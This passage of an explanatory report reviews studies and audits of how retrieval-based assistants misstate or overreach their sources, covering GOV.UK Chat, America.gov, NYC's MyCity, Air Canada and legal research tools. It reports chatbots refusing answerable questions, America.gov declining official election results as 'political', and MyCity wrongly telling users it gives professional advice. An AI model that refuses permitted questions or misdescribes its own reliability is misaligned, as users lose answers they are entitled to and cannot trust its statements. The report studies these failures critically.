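In August 2026, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires tested ready-made retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*). They loaded each product with the same 1,000 documents, one for each question in a public set of factual questions, and asked every question three times. A later check found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer to their question. The gaps were unintentional, but the team kept them as a test because a system that answers only from its documents should decline all 18 questions.

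| System | Correct when it answered | Questions declined | Gap questions answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The three products had nearly the same accuracy, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss how Gemini handled questions the guidance did not cover. It answered 53 of 54 such trials (18 questions asked three times each), and 33 of those answers were correct. The facts were public, so the model could supply many of them from training. It would be much less likely to be right about a hospital's private rules.

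All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and the test highlights a measure on which their product had the best figure. They disclose this, graded the answers blind with judges from three model families, and released their records. Their product did not come first on the overall score. Its lead over OpenAI on the gap questions is too small to be meaningful, because it comes from 3 of the 18 questions compared with 4. The evidence supports only the much larger difference between Gemini and the other two products.

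The systems also received different instructions. OpenAI's and Google's received a prompt to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept it. Gemini answered nearly every gap question despite this prompt. The Gemini model tested was a Flash model with minimal reasoning, so the result may not apply to Google's stronger models.

Checking for citations would not have identified the wrong answers. Excluding the gap questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and Gemini had retrieved text for all of its wrong answers. The usual problem was that the text was related to the question but did not settle it.

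### Two tests with health information

For *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao built Japanese-language chatbots to answer the public's questions about cancer. Some searched only the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, some searched Google, and some could not search. The website covered 31 of the 62 questions, and the other 31 came from topics on a public question-and-answer site. The researchers counted a false or unsupported statement as a hallucination if it could cause medical harm.

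| What the chatbot searched | Model | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Uncovered questions answered (of 31) | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer Center website | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer Center website | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Google | GPT-4 | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 28 | 22 | 14 |
| Nothing | GPT-4 | 31 | 31 | 23 |
| Nothing | GPT-3.5 | 31 | 31 | 25 |

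Both chatbots that used the Cancer Center's website declined every question the site did not cover. Many of these questions may have been easy to recognise, such as which mushroom works best against cancer, or a request for a hospital in a particular district of Sapporo. A question about a treatment for a slightly different group of patients from the one the site covers would be a harder test.

The GPT-4 version also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website did answer. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search or the way they stored the pages may have caused this. To the user, these refusals look the same as those caused by a real gap in the guidance.

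Only 18 of the 116 refusals across all the chatbots offered additional information. When asked about a Sapporo hospital, for example, one chatbot suggested a cancer support centre whose staff could help find one. Such a referral is far more useful than a bare refusal, and it adds little risk if the operator supplies the contact details.

ChatGPT handled gaps in its guidance less well in a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, had doctors type patients' questions about hip replacement into ChatGPT and read out the answers. For one group of 12 patients, ChatGPT was instructed to use only a hospital document. Doctors found hallucinations in 5 of its 52 answers, compared with 15 of 39 for another 12 patients whose chatbot had no document.

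The document had no information on the question for four of the five. The doctors rated two of the five "alarming", meaning that the answer could seriously harm the patient or strayed far from the subject. They corrected every error before the consultation ended, but a patient using a chatbot alone would have no doctor to do this.

Donner and colleagues do not report how many other questions fell outside the document, so the study can't establish how often ChatGPT failed to abstain. It does suggest that when a model is given a document, the remaining errors can shift to topics the document doesn't cover. Adding answers to those four questions to the document would have been a simple fix.

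### The cost of refusing too much

An assistant that declines every question never misstates the guidance, but nobody would have a reason to use it. The harm a refusal does depends on what the person can do next. "See a doctor" may be good advice for a patient at home, but it is little help to a midwife who has to start treatment.

With its original prompt, the Zanzibar assistant deflected almost a third of the Kenyan cases in this way. Ren wrote a new prompt that treated the user as a clinician, required immediate management steps before any referral, and allowed the model to name standard drugs and doses. The table compares the two prompts on the Kenyan cases and on a separate test in which the model received the correct passages.

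| Measure | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| **312 Kenyan cases** | | |
| Answers that deflected | 32.7% | 3.2% |
| Key facts included | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| **2,989 answers with the correct passages supplied** | | |
| Refusal failures | 27 | 7 |
| Unsupported additions | 28 | 55 |
| Contradictions of the passages | 51 | 44 |

The assistant became much more useful, but unsupported additions nearly doubled. They were still rare, at 1.8% of answers, and contradictions fell slightly. Potentially harmful answers rose by about nine, which could be chance. All of these figures come from model judges, and the assistant was a research prototype that nurses had not yet used in their work.

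Some additions may have been medically sound, since the judge checked only whether the passages supported them. The prompt made additions more likely by allowing the model to name standard drugs. An operator who wants fewer refusals without encouraging such additions could restrict the assistant to naming drugs that appear in the retrieved text.

The same prompt was much riskier with Gemma 3n, another model of similar size, whose dangerous answers rose from 4 to 11 out of 312. A second model reviewed the 11 and judged about 10 to be real errors. One answer recommended a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis.

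Instructions to abstain can also make models refuse questions for which they have good supporting text. When Setiawan added one, the small models answered 79.3% of such questions, down from 91.7%. Of the answers that turned into refusals, 54% had been wrong and the rest correct. Losing the correct answers to avoid the wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

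### Scoring refusals and errors together

An operator can start by separately measuring how often the assistant declines answerable questions and how often it answers unanswerable ones. CustomGPT.ai's system declined about 10% of the questions its documents could answer, compared with about 2% for OpenAI's. Unnecessary refusals therefore made up most of CustomGPT.ai's overall abstention rate of 11.1%.

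To choose between systems, the operator also has to decide how serious a wrong answer is. The scoring rule described earlier gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and a penalty for a wrong answer. On the 31 covered cancer questions, the GPT-4 chatbot gave 22 answers with no hallucinations, so it scores 22 whatever the penalty. The GPT-3.5 version gave 28 answers without hallucinations and 2 with them. If *k* is the penalty, it scores

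$$28-2k$$

The two are equal when *k* is 3. GPT-3.5 does better below that because its extra answers outweigh its errors, while GPT-4 does better above it because it is more cautious. This comparison counts vague answers as right, and the break-even point is very uncertain because there were only two hallucinations.

Do Rosario and colleagues scored the commercial systems the same way but counted any answer to a gap question as wrong, even a true one. OpenAI's system came first at every penalty they tried. Gemini scored higher than CustomGPT.ai with a 1-point penalty (0.92 to 0.84) but lower with a 9-point penalty (0.59 to 0.65).

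The result also depends on how many gap questions the test contains. Only 1.8% of the questions in this test were gaps, so answering nearly all of them lowered Gemini's score only slightly. With a 4-point penalty, Gemini scored 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai 0.77. If 10% of the questions had been gaps and both systems had behaved as they did here, Gemini would have scored about 0.40 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.65. An operator should therefore use real users' questions to estimate what share the guidance cannot answer before relying on a combined score.

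## Audits of assistants in public and professional use

Most of the experiments so far tested systems that researchers had built or set up themselves. An audit tests an assistant as its operator runs it, with the instructions and filters that outsiders can't see. GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented case, because the Government Digital Service has published the assistant's design, the evaluation criteria and the results of two public pilots.

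### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service explains that the assistant handles a question in several steps. One filter blocks inappropriate questions. In a step the team calls question routing, a language model classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and selects a type of response from a fixed set. This lets the assistant treat "Should I become self-employed?", which asks for advice, differently from "How do I register as self-employed?", which GOV.UK can answer.

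For a question about guidance, the software searches GOV.UK by meaning. Beforehand, the team removes pages that contain personal information and gives priority to authoritative, current ones. The software then reorders the results using weights for each type of document, which should help current guidance rank above older pages. Each passage goes to the model with a description of its page and the headings above it, so a rule under a heading such as "If you live in Scotland" keeps that condition even if its own text doesn't repeat it.

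A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it. If GOV.UK contains only part of an answer, the assistant should give that part and direct the user to the most relevant guidance. The team judges each version of the assistant by six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved content | Distortion or overextension of the retrieved passages |
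| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Unnecessary refusals, and answers where it should have abstained |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | Errors that begin with a bad search |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | Omission |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Different answers to the same question |
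| Reputational safety | The service limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | Harmful or embarrassing answers |

The team tried to make each change improve at least one criterion without worsening any other. This is a good rule for an assistant that relays guidance because it discourages raising the answer rate by letting the model add unsupported statements.

#### What the pilots found

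In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot by hand and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the second.

The Government Digital Service reports that answer accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. An answer in the remaining 10% may therefore be incomplete rather than false. The service credits the improvement to both its data scientists and better underlying models, but does not separate their effects.

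The assistant now answers 88% of in-scope questions. In the website pilot, some people phrased questions in ways it couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team responded by letting it ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

If the 90% refers to questions the assistant answers, the two percentages together imply that out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

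Sampling error is probably a small part of the uncertainty. If the 90% came from all 1,338 reviewed answers, its margin of error would be less than 2 percentage points. The grading method matters more. The post that announced the result does not give the automated tools' detection or false alarm rates, and such tools often miss omissions. It also reports that GOV.UK Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no scores for those assistants.

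Users' opinions are weaker evidence of faithfulness. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses the team analysed, so the margin of error is about 13 points. A satisfied user may also have received an answer that left out something important.

Showing answers sooner could affect accuracy in future versions. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and the team is considering showing the first part while the model writes the rest, which people liked in testing. But a filter that checks the whole answer can't block a sentence the user has already read, so the team expects to have to redesign some of its safeguards before making this change.

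### A tax group's test of the same service

The government officially launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. That month, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked it common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

One good answer responded to a question about whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needs to file a tax return. The assistant correctly said that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income. It added that other circumstances might still require a return and explained how the government collects the tax without one.

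In another answer, the assistant wrongly said that a person who gives a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value. Someone who relied on the answer could give away a house without expecting a tax bill.

In the third, a user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The assistant replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." This was too definite, because the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so £3,000 of rental income would change the answer. The assistant then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but someone who read only the first sentence would take it as final.

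A better first sentence would have been "No, if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." The previous section described this kind of gap, where the guidance is clear but the answer depends on a fact about the reader. The assistant can ask clarifying questions, but the user's question looks ambiguous only if the assistant takes into account that the user may have income besides a pension.

#### How both results can be right

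LITRG's test suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though the group notes that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its findings are compatible with the official figure.

Even if the assistant is 90% accurate, a tester who asks 20 questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer and a 61% chance of getting at least two. The errors that LITRG found are therefore good evidence of how the assistant can fail, but weak evidence of how often it does.

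Overall accuracy can also be high when accuracy on one topic is low. If a tenth of all questions concerned tax and the assistant got only 60% of those right, it could still reach 90% overall by getting about 93% of the others right. Tax may well be harder than average, because many answers depend on several facts about a person's income and family. The Government Digital Service could show whether it is by publishing accuracy for each topic.

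The two tests may also have used different grading standards and different versions of the assistant. A grader checking for each required item would find the £35,000 threshold in the winter fuel answer, but one who considered how people read might fail the answer for its first sentence. The pilots were over by March 2026, and the team may have changed the assistant before LITRG tried it in May.

Even if the 90% accuracy figure is right, the remaining errors are a concern because the assistant could be widely used. LITRG notes that the government wants it to reduce demand on helplines that receive more than 100,000 calls a day. If the assistant answered 10,000 questions a day at 90% accuracy, about 1,000 of those answers would be wrong or incomplete. The harm would depend on what each answer got wrong or left out.

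### General models and GOV.UK guidance

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, built a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK to test how well general chatbots answer questions about government services. It contains more than 22,000 synthetic questions, each matched to an authoritative answer from GOV.UK. The models tested include Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o.

The models were generally accurate, but each had a "long tail" of answers far worse than its average. Llama 3.1 8B stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Someone who followed that answer would go to unnecessary trouble and expense. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which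 determines which return the charity must file and when it is due.

The last two errors resemble those that guidance assistants make. The Scottish answer applied a rule outside the area it covers, and the charity answer, like the winter fuel one, assumed a fact the model should have checked. But the benchmark tests models, not finished services such as GOV.UK Chat, so its results do not measure how well that service relays the pages it retrieves.

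Claude 4.5 Haiku gave long answers that could bury the relevant facts, but when the researchers made models answer more concisely, accuracy fell. When they gave the models example answers to imitate, the answers also became shorter and contained more material that GOV.UK did not support. The Open Data Institute suggests that models told to be brief do not prioritize GOV.UK information over information from other sources. An assistant with the right page in its prompt may behave differently, but an operator who asks for shorter answers should test their accuracy again.

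Synthetic questions make a test of this size possible, but real users leave out facts, combine several problems and use the wrong names for benefits. The questions from the GOV.UK Chat pilots are better evidence of how an assistant handles such messages.

### America.gov

President Trump launched a new version of America.gov on 29 September 2026. Its assistant runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company, and is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Reporters soon noticed that some answers contradicted the president.

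ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that the America.gov assistant, when asked about fraud in the 2020 election, answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. The assistant also attributed recent global warming largely to greenhouse gas emissions from human activity. Before Trump had finished speaking at the launch, however, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies.

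The refusals were inconsistent. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that at about 9:15 the next morning the assistant refused to tell her who had won the election but told an Axios colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. In Florida, the response depended on whether the question was who had won or what federal sources reported about who had won. By the time Lotz published her article that afternoon, the assistant was answering her questions again.

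It continued to correct other political claims. On the day of the refusals, it cited official price data to reject the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

#### Why the cause is uncertain

The administration may have changed the assistant's instructions, but nobody outside it has established this. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A factual question about an election may fall close to the threshold for being refused as too political, so chance could decide whether the model answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user might receive an answer generated for another. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that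 chance might explain the changes but added that the safeguards might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

Repeated testing could narrow down the cause of a refusal. If the assistant refused a question at random half the time, all ten requests in a set would be refused in about one set in 1,000, so ten refusals in a row would point to a rule or a change of model. But ten requests within two hours might all return one stored answer, which would make them a single observation. A tester would therefore need to spread the requests over days, vary the wording and record the exact time of each one.

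The White House told reporters only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the assistant's safeguards. Without the instructions and their history, an outsider can document a change in the answers but can't reliably explain it.

#### Faithfulness, reliable sources and permitted subjects

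Even if an assistant answers "only from official government sources", it may misstate them, omit parts of them or repeat their errors.

The site's early election answers seem to have been largely faithful to the source. The Straits Times reports that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined the site on its first day and found that it generally gave answers backed by government records.

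**The source's own reliability** is a separate problem, and health information is the clearest example. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the assistant 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reports both correct and incorrect answers. She notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

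In November 2025, the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) strongly criticises the change. In August 2026, the administration was preparing to carry out an order from Trump on childhood vaccines, which he blamed for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link.

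An assistant that relayed the changed CDC page exactly would be faithful but would mislead a parent. If it corrected the page from its training, it would give the parent better information but break its promise to use only official sources. Graders could therefore give the same answer opposite marks depending on whether they check it against the page or against medical research, so an audit of health answers should report both results.

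**The operator's choice of what to relay** can lead an assistant to refuse a question that its sources settle. Government records contain the result of the 2020 election, so no gap in the guidance justifies declining to give it. The refusal Lotz received described election results as "political commentary", which is a poor description of an official count.

Operators have good reasons to exclude some subjects. GOV.UK Chat doesn't give advice, for example, and a tax assistant has no need to discuss elections. But users can't tell an excluded subject from a gap in the source unless the operator publishes its rules and the assistant gives the true reason for refusing. Auditors can look for hidden exclusions by asking the assistant about facts they have already found on official pages. These checks will matter more if the next version of America.gov, planned for early 2027, also lets people complete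 applications and renewals.

### Legal research tools

Legal tools are a demanding test of faithfulness because lawyers have to trace each answer to its authority. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They publicly registered the study and the questions before testing, so they could not quietly drop questions that the tools answered well.

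The set included 80 general research questions, 70 on matters that depend on place or time, 22 with a false premise and 30 on simple facts about cases. One general question asked whether a court had decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" when its decision didn't mention federal law. One question with a false premise asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by blocking sunlight from someone's solar panels.

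People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning it cited a source that did not support the statement or did not apply. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant answer or cited no source for its key statements. A separate grader marked 48 answers again and reached the same overall verdict on 85% of them.

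The last column below is calculated from the others. It leaves out incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | at least 17% | nearly half |

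Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar headline rates, but a lawyer had far more reason to doubt a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI than one from Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI's low response rate is easier to excuse because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' editors. Many of the questions probably fell outside that corpus, and declining those was the right response.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally likely in every word, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 21% to about 31%. This is well below Westlaw's 44%, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

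Many of the errors misrepresented a real source. One Westlaw answer stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in a case where the Court held the opposite. Another presented a company's announcement as the court's position. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the decision that had struck it down. All three answers cited real cases, so a reader would have to study the cases to find the mistakes.

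An assistant for clinical guidelines could make similar errors, because guidelines also contain statements that their authors do not endorse. A guideline might describe an older treatment before rejecting it, or report a drug company's argument before answering it. A search for the older treatment could return the description without the rejection.

#### The vendors' case and the age of the test

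The vendors had used narrower definitions of hallucination. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", meaning that the links would lead to real documents. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations as hallucinations. The tools would have done much better by those standards, but Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet them by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

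Their own definition suits lawyers better, because lawyers need a source that supports the point. But it accepts partial answers, so the rates are a poor measure of how much the answers leave out.

The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which few lawyers would ask, and less accurate on the kinds of questions lawyers normally ask. Removing the false-premise questions to make the test more realistic would therefore not have improved the results.

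The study's age is a more serious limitation. Magesh and colleagues published it in 2025 but tested the products between March and May 2024. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study outdated and criticises people who still cite its rates against vendors in 2026. It describes current tools as much better but gives no new error rates. It also notes that the vendors objected to the study but could not dispute that their products sometimes hallucinated.

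The rates of 17% to 33% therefore describe early products. The study's method is its more lasting contribution, because anyone with access could repeat it on the current versions.

Vendors have also softened their marketing claims about hallucinations. A LexisNexis post was originally titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". LexisNexis has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph that contained the original promise. Thomson Reuters once wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, but now says it aims to reduce them. Several companies tell lawyers to "trust but verify", which leaves the checking to the customer.

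### Citations in web search

The largest of these audits covers assistants that search the open web. Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They chose communities where good answers require expertise and where companies have a reason to influence what people believe. Ten models from five providers answered every question within the same 15 days.

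The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers removed citations whose pages they could not collect or assess, which left 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and the page it cited. They graded each pair on the five-level scale described earlier, in which only the lowest two levels count as failures.

By this measure, 30.6% of the citations failed. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. It mostly measures statements that the cited page does not contain, which is closer to overextension than to distortion, although the paper's summary says the failed citations "distort their sources". Intermediate grades were uncommon, so counting lost qualifiers as failures too would not have changed the results much.

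#### Good sources and faithful answers

Seo and colleagues also scored whether each source was suitable for the subject. A personal blog might be good enough for a cooking question, for example, but not for a medical one. They found that 27.1% of the citations led to unsuitable sources.

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% failed the fidelity test. Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% of its citations.

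This trade-off may not be a general rule. Models from the same provider produced similar results, apparently because they shared a search system, so the ten models are closer to five independent examples. Provider differences accounted for 88% of the variation in fidelity and 96% in suitability. Perplexity's reasoning model had a lower fidelity failure rate than its standard model (18.0% versus 34.1%), while the suitability of its sources barely changed, so a provider can improve fidelity without choosing worse sources.

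An operator with a fixed corpus has already chosen the sources, which should prevent most problems with unsuitable sources. But good sources don't guarantee that an assistant's statements are supported. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, more than twice the average share, and still had one of the higher rates of unsupported statements.

The exact rates are less certain than they might seem from the size of the dataset. One small model, GPT-4o mini, made all the judgements. It agreed well with human graders on 200 examples for each measure (a kappa of at least 0.79), but any consistent error would affect the whole dataset. A website may also have shown the researchers' software different text from what the search system gave the model being tested, in which case GPT-4o mini would mark a supported statement as fabricated.

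Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because forums often blocked their software and forum pages are more likely to be unsuitable. This reasoning works for suitability but is less convincing for fidelity, because a model can quote a forum post accurately and some of the failures the judge flagged may be false alarms.

#### How many answers contain a flawed citation

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many users encounter a flawed citation, up to 96% in the abstract and up to 90% in the introduction. The detailed results range from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for a reasoning version of Grok, and the higher figure matches the abstract. These are percentages of answers, not users, and they count an answer as flawed if any of its citations fails on fidelity, suitability or whether the source's purpose fits the question.

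Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, so 62.9% of its answers had at least one such failure. If every answer had 12.7 citations and each failed independently, about 83% of answers would have had at least one. The lower observed rate suggests that failures cluster in some answers, although variation in the number of citations per answer would also reduce it.

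If 95% of a guidance assistant's citations support its text, and each answer has ten citations with independent errors, about 40% of answers would still contain at least one citation that doesn't support the text. Operators should therefore report both the share of citations that support the text and the share of answers in which every citation does.

Links can also stop working. Between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed or were otherwise inaccessible. One model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but the user could not check it because the government had shut down that address months earlier. An operator that keeps its own copies of the guidance can avoid this by linking to the copy that the assistant used.

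### What audits and experiments can each establish

Audits can uncover faults that nobody planned to look for. A laboratory test of Gemini or Grok would not have revealed that America.gov answered a question about an election and then refused to answer it, because the behaviour may have come from instructions, stored answers or the way the site combined the two models. Audits can also measure how often problems occur among real users' questions. The GOV.UK Chat pilots could do this because thousands of users supplied the questions, while LITRG could only show that certain errors were possible.

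Outside auditors usually can't determine why an answer is wrong. LITRG knew that the capital gains answer was false, but didn't know which passages the assistant had retrieved. The search may have missed the rule on gifts, or the model may have misread it. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the right page and asking again. If it then answered correctly every time, the search would be the likely cause. The Government Digital Service can run this test because it controls the search and the model.

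Experiments also make it easier to know the right answer. Fox and colleagues could measure missed omissions because they had removed the facts themselves. Magesh and colleagues had to read the cited cases and decide whether each answer was right, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. But an experimenter chooses which faults to plant, so the results don't measure how common those faults are in a live service.

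Experiments and audits both become outdated, but audits are harder to repeat. A researcher can rerun an experiment as long as the same model and documents are available. An operator can change a live assistant without telling anyone, and outsiders then cannot return to the earlier version. Auditors should therefore save each full answer, its links and the time of the request.

An operator can use an audit to decide which experiment to run next. To follow up on the winter fuel answer, for example, the operator could write 100 questions in which a user mentions only one source of income, then ask each again with the total income included. Comparing the two sets would show how often the assistant gives an unconditional "no" because it has assumed the missing fact, and whether a new instruction prevents this.

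## What happens when people rely on the answer

A wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it. Court rulings, press investigations and a city audit describe cases where people relied on a faulty answer or could easily have done so. Experiments measure how often readers check an answer's sources and what makes them trust the answer.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week and was refused (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

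The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

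The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He found Moffatt's reliance reasonable and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He did not decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada never supplied the terms it relied on.

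The chatbot's reply distorted the linked page by reversing its rule on late applications. The cause is unknown. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person may have written the reply in advance. This makes the case weak evidence of how language models fail, but it is still good evidence that people rely on an official chatbot even when it links to the correct page.

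Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be. An employee estimated the reduced fare, but there is no evidence that the two discussed late applications. A person can therefore check part of an answer with a human expert and still miss an error in the rest.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched an assistant for business owners in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In spring 2024, reporters found that many of the assistant's answers would lead businesses to break the law. The examples below come from The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) and Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024).

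| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | Businesses can take a share of workers' tips | They cannot |
| Cash | Businesses can refuse it | A 2020 city law requires them to accept it |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords can turn away tenants who use them | They cannot, except in rare circumstances |
| Dismissal | An employer can fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment | This is illegal |
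| Food waste | Businesses do not have to compost | The city requires it |

The voucher answer contradicted the city's own website, which, as Quartz noted, described this kind of discrimination as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The reports don't establish whether the page was missing from the chatbot's corpus, the search failed to find it, or the model misread it. Microsoft told Offenhartz only that it was working with the city to make the answers accurate and grounded in official documents.

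Another answer looks more like overextension. When asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, the chatbot said yes and advised telling the customers. It seems very unlikely that any city web page supports this.

After the first reports, the city strengthened the warning on the chatbot's page, telling users to "always double-check" the information and not to treat it as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

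#### The city's accuracy figures

The problems continued into 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave useful information about summer programmes for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

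The city's technology office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions users asked. Dividing by the number of questions, they calculated accuracy rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

User ratings were no better as a measure of accuracy. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is an error rate, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and the office's calculation treats everyone who left none as satisfied.

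In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said he would close it to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports. People testing the chatbot found the known errors, so it is unclear how many businesses followed its advice or what it cost them.

### A legal brief with real cases and invented quotations

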